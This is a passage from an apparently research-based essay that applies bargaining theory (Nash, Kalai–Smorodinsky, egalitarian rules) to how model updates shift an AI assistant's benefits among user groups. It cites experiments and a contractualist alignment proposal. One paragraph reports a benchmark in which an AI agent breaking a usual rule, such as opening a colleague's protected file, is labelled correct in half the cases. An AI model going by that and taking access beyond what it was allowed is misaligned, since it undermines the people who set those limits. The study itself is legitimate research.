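| Value to Alice | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Value to Bob | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

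The four hours are worth 8 to each of them, so each must get at least 4. Alice then needs most of the first hour, and the only efficient division gives her all of it and Bob the rest, for benefits of (6, 8). The fifth hour is worth nothing to Bob, but it raises the total to 14 for Alice, so she must now get at least 7. Giving her the last two hours achieves this and reduces Bob's benefit least, but it still leaves him with at most 6, down from 8.

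The same paper describes, only as a benchmark, a rule that gives each of n people exactly 1/n of the total by their own valuation and throws the rest away. Nobody ever loses under this rule when there is more to share, but it wastes a great deal, as the outcome (3, 3) does on the server. The paper also considers two less wasteful rules. Equalising everyone's fraction of the total guarantees each person at least an equal share, but growth can make someone worse off. Equalising absolute values protects everyone from such losses, but can leave someone with less than an equal share. Choosing between these two rules involves the same trade-off as choosing between the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules.

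For two people, the paper finds a rule for unbroken blocks that guarantees equal shares, harms nobody when there is more to share, and is weakly Pareto optimal. As of 2017, it was not known whether such a rule exists for more people. On the server, no rule has all three properties, even for two people.

### Goods that are useful on their own

Alice's memory is useless to her without processing power, but the conflict disappears when each good is worth the same to a person whatever else they have. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016), in *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, show that the Nash rule is then efficient, gives everyone at least the value of an equal share and leaves nobody worse off when there are more goods. They conclude that some complementarity between goods is essential to the impossibility. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai have a similar result for dividing land. They also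 prove that, among rules that maximise a sum of increasing functions of people's benefits, only Nash's both guarantees everyone at least the value of an equal share and keeps the promise of no loss.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin compare the Nash rule with one that equalises the fraction of the total that each person gets, by their own valuation. They call the second rule egalitarian, but it corresponds to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule here, with leximin applied to the fractions. In their example, three people share three goods, and each values a different one at 3 and the others at 1. Both rules give everyone their favourite. A fourth good then arrives, worth nothing to the first person and 4 to each of the others. The Nash rule splits it between those two, for benefits of (3, 5, 5). The first person then has three fifths of their total, and the others have five ninths of theirs. To equalise these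 fractions, the second rule moves about 7 per cent of the first person's good to the others, which reduces the first person's benefit from 3 to 2.80.

The Nash rule has its own drawback in this setting, which is that it doesn't reward flexibility. Suppose three people each want only one good, a different one each, and a fourth person likes all three goods equally. The Nash rule gives each specialist three quarters of their good and the fourth person a quarter of every good, which is just an equal share. Equalising fractions would give each specialist half of their good and the fourth person half of every good. Bogomolnaia and Moulin accept the objection to the Nash rule as valid, but they think that half of every good is too much for the fourth person.

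For an AI system, the positive result would cover groups that divide the use of several tools, provided each tool is useful by itself. It would not cover groups that must share one behaviour, or the language-lesson example, where fluency was valuable only together with hours.

### Starting from the last agreement

Groups may also want to keep what they have already gained. The simplest way to ensure this is to make the last agreement the new disagreement point after every update. All three rules give each group at least its disagreement benefit, so no group can lose as long as the old agreement is still possible.

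In the school example, the parents who wanted hints (group 2) fell from 0.75 to 0.7 under the Nash rule. If the district starts from the old agreement, (0.75, 0.75), the rule maximises the product of the two groups' gains over it, (x − 0.75)(0.25 − 0.3x), where x is what group 1 gets. The product is largest at x = 0.792, where group 2 gets 0.763. To reach this outcome, the district would use the new behaviour on about 79 per cent of assignments and hints on the others. The table compares the three rules.

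| Rule | Starting from no agreement | Starting from the last agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (1, 0.70) | (0.792, 0.763) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.769, 0.769) | (0.792, 0.763) |
| Egalitarian | (0.769, 0.769) | (0.769, 0.769) |

Under the Nash rule, protecting group 2 removes most of the update's gain in total benefit, which rises from 1.5 to 1.55 instead of 1.7. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the protection slightly hurts group 2, which would have got 0.769 without it. With the protection, the rule is based on how far each group could rise above the old agreement, which is 0.083 for group 1 and 0.025 for group 2. Each group gets half of its possible gain.

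Starting from the last agreement also lets any group veto a change, however small its loss would be. Suppose both groups have 1 and an update adds an exam-coaching mode worth 100 to group 1 and nothing to group 2. No other option gives both groups at least 1, so the outcome stays at (1, 1) under all three rules, even though giving up 0.01 would let group 2 raise group 1 from 1 to 1.99. If group 1 can compensate group 2 in some other way, the two can bargain over a concession. Otherwise, the new mode goes unused.

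Another drawback is that the outcome depends on the order in which abilities arrive. Suppose the school's first update is followed by its mirror image, a behaviour that gives group 2 everything it wants and group 1 only 0.7. The final feasible set is then symmetric, and a district that starts from no agreement gives both groups 0.85 under any of the three rules. A district that applies the Nash rule from the last agreement ends at about (0.865, 0.835), or at about (0.835, 0.865) if the updates arrive in the other order.

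The difference can be much larger. In the example with two rectangles, a district that begins with (3, 1) and later gains the option (1, 3) stays at (3, 1), while a district that gains them in the opposite order stays at (1, 3). Both now have the same assistant, and a district using the rule for the first time would pick (2, 2). Each group therefore has a reason to push for its preferred abilities to be developed first. Whoever decides the order of development would also decide how much each group gets, probably without meaning to.

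### Bargaining in stages

Kalai's step-by-step property rules out this dependence on order. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, writes it as

μ(T, d) = μ(T, μ(S, d)),

where μ is the rule, d the disagreement point, and T an expansion of S. On the left, the groups bargain over T all at once. On the right, they first agree on an outcome in S and then use it as the disagreement point when they bargain over T. The two must give the same result.

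The egalitarian rule has this property. If it gives both groups t in S and t′ in T, then bargaining over T from (t, t) adds t′ − t to each and ends at (t′, t′). Rules that divide gains in any other fixed proportion also have the property. In the example with two rectangles, the egalitarian rule gives (1, 1) and then (2, 2), whichever rectangle comes first. Neither group can gain from a head start, because the rule never gives the favoured group the 3 available to it.

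The property makes a separate promise of no loss unnecessary. The right-hand side is what the rule picks in T when the old outcome is the disagreement point, so if the rule never gives a group less than its disagreement benefit, no group gets less in T than in S. Every such rule is therefore strongly monotonic, and under the other conditions of Kalai's theorem it must be proportional. So a district that wants groups to keep past gains, and wants the outcome not to depend on the order of updates, needs a common scale for the groups' benefits.

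Rachmilevitch proves that the proportional rules are also the only ones that satisfy three mild conditions and one about interim agreements. Suppose two groups know what they would have without an agreement but don't yet know whether a planned ability will work. They can wait to find out, but talks may break down in the meantime and leave them without an agreement. To insure against this, they could sign an interim agreement that makes both better off if the talks fail. They may hesitate, though, because an interim agreement can change the final one. Rachmilevitch's condition is that there is always an interim agreement that makes everyone better off than having no agreement and leaves the final outcome the same, whether or not the ability works.

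The tariff negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join shows how the Nash rule fails. Suppose the two sides don't know whether the feasible set will be the triangle or the larger set that contains it. Starting from zero, the Nash outcomes are (0.5, 0.5) for the triangle and (0.667, 0.577) for the larger set. An interim agreement of (0.2, 0.2) would not change the first outcome but would move the second to (0.655, 0.587). This lowers the Union's payoff, so it has a reason to refuse the agreement. On a smooth edge, the Nash outcome stays the same only if the interim agreement lies on the straight line from the disagreement point to that outcome. The two outcomes lie in different directions from zero, so no interim agreement keeps both the same.

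Rachmilevitch considers an alternative, a contract that specifies one outcome if the ability works and another if it doesn't. He objects that such contracts may be complicated and costly, and that they take effect only once the uncertainty is over, so they offer no protection if talks break down earlier. But they can let the groups trade a loss in one case for a gain in the other.

### Agreeing before the update

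Suppose the district's next update is equally likely to favour either group. It adds either the behaviour that gives (1, 0.7) or one that gives (0.7, 1). Under the Nash rule, each group has an equal chance of getting 1 or 0.7, an average of 0.85. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules give each group 0.769 in both cases. A group that doesn't know whom the update will favour, and cares only about its average benefit, would therefore choose the Nash rule, even though one of the groups will certainly lose.

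| Arrangement | If the update favours group 1 | Average for each group |
|---|---|---|
| No update | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.75 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky or egalitarian, applied after the update | (0.769, 0.769) | 0.769 |
| Nash, starting from the last agreement | (0.792, 0.763) | 0.777 |
| Best arrangement in which nobody falls below 0.75 | (0.833, 0.75) | 0.792 |
| Nash, applied after the update | (1, 0.70) | 0.85 |

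So even the best possible promise of no loss reduces the average gain from the update by more than half, 0.058 out of 0.1. To avoid losing 0.05 half of the time, each group gives up a further 0.167 the other half of the time.

All three rules, not just Nash, pick (0.85, 0.85) if the groups bargain before the update over their average benefits, because no plan can give both groups a higher average. Under the egalitarian rule, the district then uses the behaviour that gives (1, 0.7) if the update favours group 1 and the one that gives (0.7, 1) if it favours group 2. Applied after the update, the same rule gives each group 0.769. Myerson (1981) calls such differences the timing effect and studies their consequences in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*.

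Myerson proves two theorems about rules for choosing among combinations of benefits:

- If a rule is Pareto optimal, and applying it before the uncertainty is resolved always gives the same average benefits as applying it afterwards, then the rule must be utilitarian.
- If a rule is Pareto optimal and satisfies Nash's independence requirement, and if no group ever gets a lower average by agreeing early, then the rule must be utilitarian or egalitarian.

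The utilitarian rule has no timing effect because the largest average total is the average of the largest totals. But it is also the rule that gives Bob no tasks after the server gets more processing power. Under the egalitarian rule, an early agreement can help both groups and never hurts either.

Because the Nash rule is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, an early agreement must sometimes leave a group worse off on average than waiting would. Suppose an update is equally likely to lead to the unit square, where both groups can have 1, or to the triangle x + 2y ≤ 4. If the groups wait, the Nash rule gives (1, 1) in the square and (2, 1) in the triangle, for averages of (1.5, 1). If they bargain early over the averages, the rule gives (1.75, 0.875), which has a larger product. The groups still get (1, 1) in the square but get (2.5, 0.75) in the triangle, so group 2 would rather wait.

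An early agreement also has to be binding. Once the update has favoured group 1, group 2 has 0.7 but would get 0.769 if the district applied the egalitarian rule afresh, so it has reason to ask for that. If the district agrees each time, no group can count on getting 1 when an update favours it, and the average falls back to 0.769.

### When the same group loses each time

The averaging argument depends on the odds. If the update favours group 1 with probability p, group 2's average under the Nash rule is 1 − 0.3p. This falls below the 0.769 that the egalitarian rule guarantees once p is above about 77 per cent, and below the 0.75 that group 2 had without any update once p is above 83 per cent. An early agreement under the egalitarian rule also loses most of its benefit, because the groups have little to trade when there is little doubt about who will be favoured. When p is 90 per cent, the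 best equal average is 0.785, barely more than equal gains after the update would give.

If the favoured group changes from one update to the next, the losses can be temporary. When the mirror-image update follows the first one, the outcome under the Nash rule moves from (1, 0.7) to (0.85, 0.85), and group 2 has more than it started with. But the developer chooses which abilities to train, and it could favour the same group every time, such as one that pays more or produces more of the data used to train its models. The other group's losses may then not average out over many updates.

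Such repeated losses are limited under the Nash rule. Its outcome depends only on the current feasible set, so if no options disappear, any number of updates has the same effect as a single expansion. With two groups, each therefore keeps more than half of the most it has ever had, and with n groups, more than 1/n.

Even with fair odds, the people who lose may not be the people who later gain. A child who starts school just after an update that favoured the other group may leave before the next one arrives. Gains and losses can even out for the district over many years, but each family has only the few years in which its children use the assistant. The argument works best for groups with a stable membership and a long future, such as a religious community or a profession, and worst for parents.

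## Which guarantee would give a group reason to trust continued AI development?

Parents who expect the next update to leave them worse off have a reason to want it stopped. Economists have used this incentive to argue for rules under which nobody loses. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* states that when people own things in common, someone who can lose when there is more to share has an incentive to sabotage the discovery of new goods, or to add new burdens. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai connect the early interest in monotonicity with the throw-away paradox, which Aumann and Peleg described in 1974 and in which a person ends up better off by discarding some of their initial goods.

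### What a group gains by stopping an update

Moulin (2002), in *Fair Distribution*, gives an example in which one person loses everything when a shared resource grows. Two people share the resource under the utilitarian rule, which maximises their total benefit. The first gets a benefit of 2 from every unit. The second gets 1 from each of the first ten units they receive and 4 from each unit after that. With ten units, the rule gives them all to the first person, for a benefit of 20. With twenty, it gives them all to the second person, for a benefit of 50, and the first gets nothing.

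The switch happens at fifteen units. If the first person could destroy slightly more than five of the ten new units, the rule would give them everything left, for a benefit of almost 30. That is more than they had before the growth, but the total benefit would fall from 50 to under 30.

Destroying part of the gain does not always help. In the server example, the Nash rule gives Bob 4 tasks when there are 12 units of processing power. As the number of units P rises from 12 to 15, he gets (24 − P)/3 tasks, which falls to 3 and stays there up to 24 units. If the owner adds 12 units, Bob gains nothing by destroying nine of them. Halving the purchase would not help him either, so he has a reason to oppose all of it.

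Under the egalitarian rule, no group has reason to resist updates that only add options. However, the argument for offering this protection depends on who the groups are. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* bases the requirement on the principle that people who own goods in common should all do better when they own more. Pupils and parents don't own the school assistant, and a developer could reply that it owes them no share of growth that it paid for. The argument from incentives doesn't depend on ownership, but it does require a group that expects to lose and can do something about it, and either condition can fail.

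### When the expected gain is large

A group that expects to gain on average may accept the risk of a loss, as under the Nash rule when an update is equally likely to favour either group. But a change that raises the average benefit across everyone can still lower the average benefit of the people who have to approve it. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, show that uncertainty about who will gain or lose creates a bias towards leaving things as they are, so some reforms that would have enough support once adopted don't have it beforehand.

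Suppose a hundred groups, each with a benefit of 1, vote on an update. Forty know that they will gain 1. Of the other sixty, twenty will gain 1 and forty will lose 0.8, but none of the sixty knows which it will be. Each of the sixty expects to lose 0.2 on average, so the update fails by sixty votes to forty. If the developer released it anyway, sixty groups would gain and would vote to keep it, and the total benefit would rise by 28.

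A limit on losses could change the vote. If no group could lose more than 0.4, each of the sixty would expect to gain about 0.07 and would vote for the update. They would break even if the limit were half of what they have. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules guarantee that each group keeps at least half of its old benefit when two groups share a system, but only about a hundredth when a hundred groups do.

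Support for an AI update after its release is weak evidence that nobody lost from it. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on Fernandez and Rodrik's article of the same title, argues that people respond to a reform by moving into the activities that benefit from it. They then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it beforehand knowing exactly how it would affect them. Similarly, a school that has rewritten its lessons around a new assistant might refuse to return to the old one, although it would originally have preferred to keep it.

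### Groups that cannot block an update

Many groups that could lose have no way to stop development. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002) models political elites who fear that economic change will cost them their position. Elites are unlikely to block development when they face strong competition or are highly entrenched. They block it when competition is limited and change threatens their power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to interpret why Britain, Germany and the United States industrialised in the nineteenth century, while the landed aristocracy in Russia and Austria-Hungary blocked development.

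If the same holds for AI, the size of a group's loss does not determine whether it will resist successfully. A government or a large customer can delay a release, but people who write fiction with a chatbot probably can't. A developer that offered guarantees only to avoid opposition would offer them to the government and the large customer, but probably not to the fiction writers.

The writers need a guarantee more, because they can do little after a loss, so the case for giving them one has to rest mainly on fairness. They still have some leverage, because developers train models on people's comparisons of responses, and a group that expects to lose can refuse to make these comparisons or give misleading ones. Chen and Maskin had this kind of problem in mind when they argued that bargainers who can damage each other's production need a rule that removes the incentive to do so.

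### What a group can check

A promise is of little use to a group that would not notice if someone broke it. The table lists what a group must know to tell whether each promise has been kept. The last column gives ways the group can lose the promised protection even if the developer applies the rule correctly. It omits withdrawing old options and changing a group's fallback, because either can remove the protection under every promise.

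| Promise | What the group must know | What else can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Nash: keep more than 1/n of the old benefit | Its own benefit before and after, and the number of groups | A choice between finished models, without lotteries |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky: no loss unless another group's aspiration rises | Its own benefit, and every other group's aspiration | Another group's exaggerated aspiration |
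| Egalitarian: no loss | Its own benefit before and after | A change in the common scale |
| Leximin: the smallest benefit never falls | Every group's benefit on the common scale | A change in the common scale |
| Any rule that starts from the last agreement: no loss | Its own benefit before and after | Nothing else, but any group can veto a change |

The broadest promise, that a group will not lose, is also one of the easiest to check. The group only has to compare the new assistant with the old one by its own standards. Whoever applies the egalitarian rule needs a common scale to compare benefits across groups, but a group can tell whether its own benefit fell without that scale. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, some losses don't break the promise, so a group that has lost must also learn what the new model can do for everyone else to tell whether its loss was a breach.

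Even comparing its own benefits takes a group some work. Suppose a group of parents prefers the new assistant's answer in only 45 per cent of cases. They would need nearly 800 comparisons to have an 80 per cent chance of telling this apart from an even split at the usual standard of statistical significance. Few groups will make that many, and if the developer makes them instead, the parents have to trust its report.

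The Nash rule has an advantage when a group wants to check that the developer used the right rule. If each group's benefit under any other option is divided by its benefit under the Nash outcome, the ratios add up to at most n, the number of groups. A single option with a larger sum therefore proves that the developer did not pick the Nash outcome. Suppose the district claims that (0.75, 0.775) is the Nash outcome in the larger feasible set of the first school example. For the option (1, 0.7), the ratios are about 1.33 and 0.90. They add up to about 2.24, which is more than 2, so the claim is false. Each group can supply its own ratio, and nobody has to compare one group's benefit with another's. Confirming that a choice is right is harder, because it requires knowing every option.

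All these checks rely on what groups report about themselves, and under each rule a group can gain by lying. The exam-coaching mode is worth 2 to group 1. If group 1 claims that it is worth 4, its true benefit under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule rises from 1.33 to 1.43, and group 2's falls from 0.67 to 0.57. Under the Nash rule, the same lie moves the true benefits from (1, 1) to (1.33, 0.67). The egalitarian outcome stays at (1, 1), but under that rule a group can gain by understating its benefit. For example, when the two benefits can add up to at most 1, a group that reports only half of its real benefit gets 2/3 instead of 1/2.

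A false report of this kind, if made between two updates, changes the scale and so breaks the egalitarian promise. Group 2 could then fall from 1/2 to 1/3 without any change in the assistant. A developer could prevent this by fixing the scale before anyone knows what the next model will do, but then the developer could not correct the scale when people discover benefits they had not imagined.

### When other groups' aspirations keep rising

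The Kalai–Smorodinsky guarantee no longer holds once another group's aspiration rises, and new AI abilities raise aspirations all the time. But a small rise in other groups' aspirations can cause only a small loss, so the guarantee may still have some value to a group thinking about ten years of AI development.

Suppose an update multiplies group i's aspiration by gᵢ, and let g be the largest of these factors. Before the update, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gave every group the same fraction k of its aspiration. The old outcome is still available and now gives group i the fraction k/gᵢ of its new aspiration, which is at least k/g. By free disposal, all groups can get exactly k/g at once, so the rule gives them at least that much. Group i therefore keeps at least gᵢ/g of its old benefit.

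Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, if an update raises one group's aspiration by 10 per cent and leaves the others unchanged, nobody loses more than about 9 per cent. The Nash rule has no such limit, since the parents in the first school example lost although no aspiration changed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also lets a group tell in advance which developments threaten it. The group has much more reason to worry when the developer concentrates on someone else's favourite uses than when a model improves at everything together.

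The argument against relying on this limit is that the small losses it allows add up. If one group's aspiration grows by 10 per cent with each of ten releases, it reaches 2.6 times its original level, and the others can then lose up to 61 per cent of their benefit. The possible loss is smaller with two groups, but group 2 would still lose about 38 per cent of its benefit from an exam-coaching mode worth 2.6 to group 1.

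Groups that already have what they want are the most exposed. Suppose some parents want only reliable help with fractions, and the assistant already provides it. No later model can raise their aspiration, so their g stays at 1 while everyone else's grows. They gain nothing from development and can lose at each step. The promise is worth considerably more to a group with wide and growing ambitions, because its aspiration is likely to rise along with the others'.

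### Rawls, Gauthier and the defence of Nash

Moulin lists four principles that people use to justify a division: compensation, reward, rights that exist independently of the goods, and fitness, meaning that resources should go to whoever makes the best use of them. He illustrates them with a story, which he credits to Plato, about one flute and four children. Under compensation, the flute goes to the child with the fewest toys; under reward, to the child who cleaned and repaired it; under the right of property, to the child whose father owns it; and under fitness, to the child who plays best. Compensation supports equal benefits, and one form of fitness supports the largest total benefit.

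The egalitarian rule is often associated with John Rawls. His difference principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), holds that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. He meant it for a society's basic institutions and for goods such as income and opportunity, so applying it to a shared assistant is an analogy.

Rawls's difference principle supports a promise that the position of the worst-off will never get worse, but not a promise that each group will keep what it has. It allows inequality that does not hurt the worst-off, so it does not require holding group 1 down to 1 when (3, 1) is available. Rawls also considered leximin, which puts the worst-off first, then the second worst-off, and so on. If (2, 2) later becomes available, both versions favour moving to it, even though group 1 loses a third of its benefit.

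David Gauthier defended a principle close to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Each person first claims the most they could get from cooperation, and then everyone has to concede something. A person's relative concession is the fraction of their possible gain that they give up. If disagreement gives everyone zero, this is (aᵢ − xᵢ)/aᵢ for someone who claims aᵢ and receives xᵢ. Gauthier argued that rational people would make the largest relative concession as small as possible. For two people, this picks the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome.

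After the exam-coaching update, keeping the assistant at (1, 1) requires a concession of one half from group 1 and none from group 2. At (4/3, 2/3), each group concedes one third. Gauthier's principle therefore supports moving to (4/3, 2/3), even though group 2 loses a third of its benefit. Group 2 objects that it gets less than it used to, but concessions are measured from the most each group could get now.

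Defenders of the Nash solution usually point out that everyone gains compared with having no agreement, and that any change giving one group a percentage gain would impose percentage losses on the others that are at least as large in total. This makes the outcome a plausible compromise at any one moment, but it gives a group no reason to expect that the next compromise will be as good for it as the last one.

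So none of the three positions supports promising each group that its benefit will never fall. The case for such a promise has to rest on something else, such as the incentive argument, common ownership, or the plans people have built on what they already have.

### Protecting people who began with more

A promise to protect past gains can preserve an unfair advantage. In the example with two rectangles, if group 1's preferred ability comes first, a district that keeps this promise stays at (3, 1) forever, even after (2, 2) becomes available.

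The egalitarian rule partly answers this objection, because the groups' gains start equal and stay equal. But equal gains leave people unequal if their fallbacks were unequal, as when only one group can afford a private tutoring app. Rawls objected to letting bargaining strength determine what is just, and he would have objected to the larger share that the app gives its owners for the same reason.

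Another reply is that people rely on what they have. A teacher who has planned a year of lessons around the assistant loses the plans as well as the assistant. This seems a good reason to protect past benefits for a while, but a weak reason to protect them for ever. A district could instead promise that no group will lose more than 10 per cent of its benefit in any one update. Starting from (3, 1), group 1's benefit would fall to 2.7, 2.43 and 2.19, and reach 2 at the fourth update. The outcome would also end at (2, 2) if the assistant had suited group 2 first, so the order in which abilities arrived would affect only the transition.

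This weaker promise is easy for a group to check, and it gives people time to adapt. But it also gives the losing group a reason to resist each step, so the incentive problem remains.

### A contractualist proposal for AI

Contractualism, the idea of choosing what people would agree to, has entered AI alignment. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI system should act on the agreement that the affected people would reach under ideal conditions. Working this out for every decision would take too many resources, so they propose that the system choose a less demanding method based on the stakes and how unusual the case is. For example, it might follow a known rule or simulate a negotiation between the people involved.

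They suggest measuring an agreement by the Nash product of everyone's gains over a baseline without cooperation. The system then picks the method with the highest expected value of

Δu₁ · Δu₂ · … · Δu_N − C,

where Δuᵢ is person i's gain from the arrangement that the method leads to, and C is the cost of using the method. They present this as one compelling way of formalising the proposal, and note that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is another account of what rational people would agree to.

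The researchers wrote the cases and labelled the right answers themselves. The second set had 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a research colleague who cannot be reached. Following the usual rule was right in half of them, and in the other half everyone would benefit if the agent broke it. Models prompted to follow rules did well on the first half and poorly on the second. Models prompted to simulate a bargain were nearly perfect on both but produced the most text. Models told to choose a method first fell between the other two groups in accuracy and in the amount of text they produced.

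The labels came from the contractualist ideal, so the results show that the models can carry out this kind of reasoning, but not that the people affected would accept the outcome. Each case was also a single decision with fixed options, so the experiment gives no evidence about what happens to a group when its options grow.

The proposal guarantees each person an improvement on their best alternative to the agreement. This is weaker than a guarantee that they will do no worse than before. Levine and colleagues consider it an advantage that a system can simulate a new agreement and replace its old rule when circumstances change. Under the Nash product, such a renegotiation took the parents who wanted hints from 0.75 to 0.7, a loss that keeping the old rule would have prevented.

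The formula also loses an attraction of the Nash rule. Multiplying one person's benefits by a constant does not change which arrangement has the largest product, but it does change the size of the product relative to the cost C. Suppose keeping the old rule leads to the worked-example mode, with a product of 0.5625 and a cost of 0.01, while a simulated bargain leads to the new behaviour, with a product of 0.7 and a cost of 0.2. The net values are 0.55 and 0.50, so the system keeps the old rule and the parents are safe. If someone measures group 2's benefit in units a tenth of the size, both products grow tenfold and the net values become 5.6 and 6.8, so the system bargains and the parents lose. A developer who uses this formula therefore has to choose a scale.

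### How people divide money in experiments

Laboratory experiments can test whether people bargain in the way these rules describe. In one of the earliest, reported in *Two-Person Bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen (1974) put sixty male students in pairs and offered each pair money if they could agree how to divide it. Ten pairs divided a dollar. Another ten divided a dollar, but the first player could not get more than 60 cents. The last ten divided sixty poker chips, each worth 2 cents to the first player and 1 cent to the second. The table gives the first player's money first, in cents.

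| Task | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | What all ten pairs chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dollar | (50, 50) | (50, 50) | (50, 50) | (50, 50) |
| One dollar, first player limited to 60 cents | (50, 50) | (37.5, 62.5) | (50, 50) | (50, 50) |
| Sixty chips | (60, 30) | (60, 30) | (40, 40) | (40, 40) |

Every pair chose equal money, even when this meant giving the first player only twenty of the sixty chips. Of the three rules, only the egalitarian rule fits all the results. Nydegger and Owen concluded that the second task supports Nash's independence requirement over the monotonicity requirement of Kalai and Smorodinsky. The task does count against the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, under which the second player would have lost 12.5 cents when the 60-cent limit was lifted. But the result is consistent with monotonicity itself, because lifting the limit expanded the options and neither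 player got less.

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, tested more situations with 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. In each round, two anonymously paired participants had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, and could exchange offers and messages. They earned real money from the eggs their hens laid. The number of eggs per hen, the taxes and the number of hens each person would get without an agreement varied between rounds.

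The participants reached an agreement 86 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent of the agreements divided all the hens. When one participant's hens laid twice as many eggs, the most common agreement gave that person 50 hens and the other 100, so both earned the same. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules would have given each 75 hens. Both rules predicted the agreements poorly overall.

To test monotonicity, Navarro and Veszteg introduced a 66 per cent tax on one participant's earnings above a threshold. In two situations, the threshold was low enough to rule out the otherwise common equal split, and the taxed participants earned over 10 units less (a unit was one euro cent or one yen). Navarro and Veszteg count this as support for individual monotonicity. When they compared each situation directly with its untaxed version, the difference was clear in both cities for one situation but only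 in Tokyo for the other.

The same figures fit the broader guarantee, strong monotonicity, less well. Removing the tax only adds options, so it is an expansion. Their regression estimates that participants earned roughly 10 units more on average when their partner paid the tax in these two situations, so removing it would lower their earnings by about that much. Individual monotonicity permits this loss because the partner's aspiration rises, but strong monotonicity forbids it. People who talk freely to each other may therefore still reach agreements that leave one side worse off when the options grow.

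Fallbacks also mattered less than the theory assumes. In five of the twelve situations, equal money would have left one participant with less than they could get by refusing to agree. Some accepted it anyway, and in two of these situations fewer than half of the agreements gave both sides at least their fallback. On average, the deal-me-out rule came closest to the agreements. It gives both people equal totals unless that would leave one below their fallback, in which case that person gets the fallback and the other gets the rest.

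Deal-me-out would avoid the loss from the private tutoring app, where all three main rules chose (0.8, 0.4) and group 2 fell from 0.5 to 0.4. It gives (0.6, 0.6) instead, which group 1 should accept because 0.6 is more than the 0.4 it would get from the app alone. The app starts to reduce group 2's outcome only when the app is worth more than 0.6 to group 1, and group 2 falls below its original 0.5 only when the app is worth more than 0.7. If new options leave the fallbacks unchanged, nobody loses under deal-me-out, just as under the egalitarian rule. Like that rule, deal-me-out needs a common scale, but the scale must also cover the fallbacks.

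These experiments cannot settle which rule a developer should use. Most participants were students dividing small sums, and money gave them a common unit that both could see. Navarro and Veszteg link the preference for equality to situations where people can see each other's payoffs. Parents who disagree about hints have no common unit, and may not know how much the other group cares. The participants also bargained for themselves, while a school district decides on behalf of groups.

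No participant in these studies saw their own benefit fall after an update. Navarro and Veszteg gave each participant a new partner every round and compared the rounds. An experiment could address the question more directly by letting a pair reach an agreement, then adding options and asking both people what a fair new agreement would be. It could also measure whether someone who had lost would pay to remove the new options, which would directly test the argument from incentives.

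### What "benefits everyone" could mean

Developers also make promises about shared benefit. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and commits to avoiding uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. The charter does not promise that a new model will leave no group worse off.

A promise to benefit everyone can mean that people gain in total, that each group does better than it would without AI, or that each group does better than it did with the last model. Suppose the exam-coaching mode is worth 10 to group 1 and the district uses the Nash rule. The two groups' benefits move from (1, 1) to (5, 0.56). The total rises from 2 to 5.56 and both groups are still better off than without the assistant, so the update meets the first two senses of the promise. It fails the third because group 2 loses 44 per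 cent of its benefit.

Group 2 could hold a developer to such a promise only if the promise stated what would be compared. For example, the developer could promise that each group will rate the new model at least as highly as the previous one on tasks the group chooses, and that it will keep the previous model available if any group does not. A group could check this without knowing any other group's aspirations, and a higher total across groups would not be enough to fulfil the promise.
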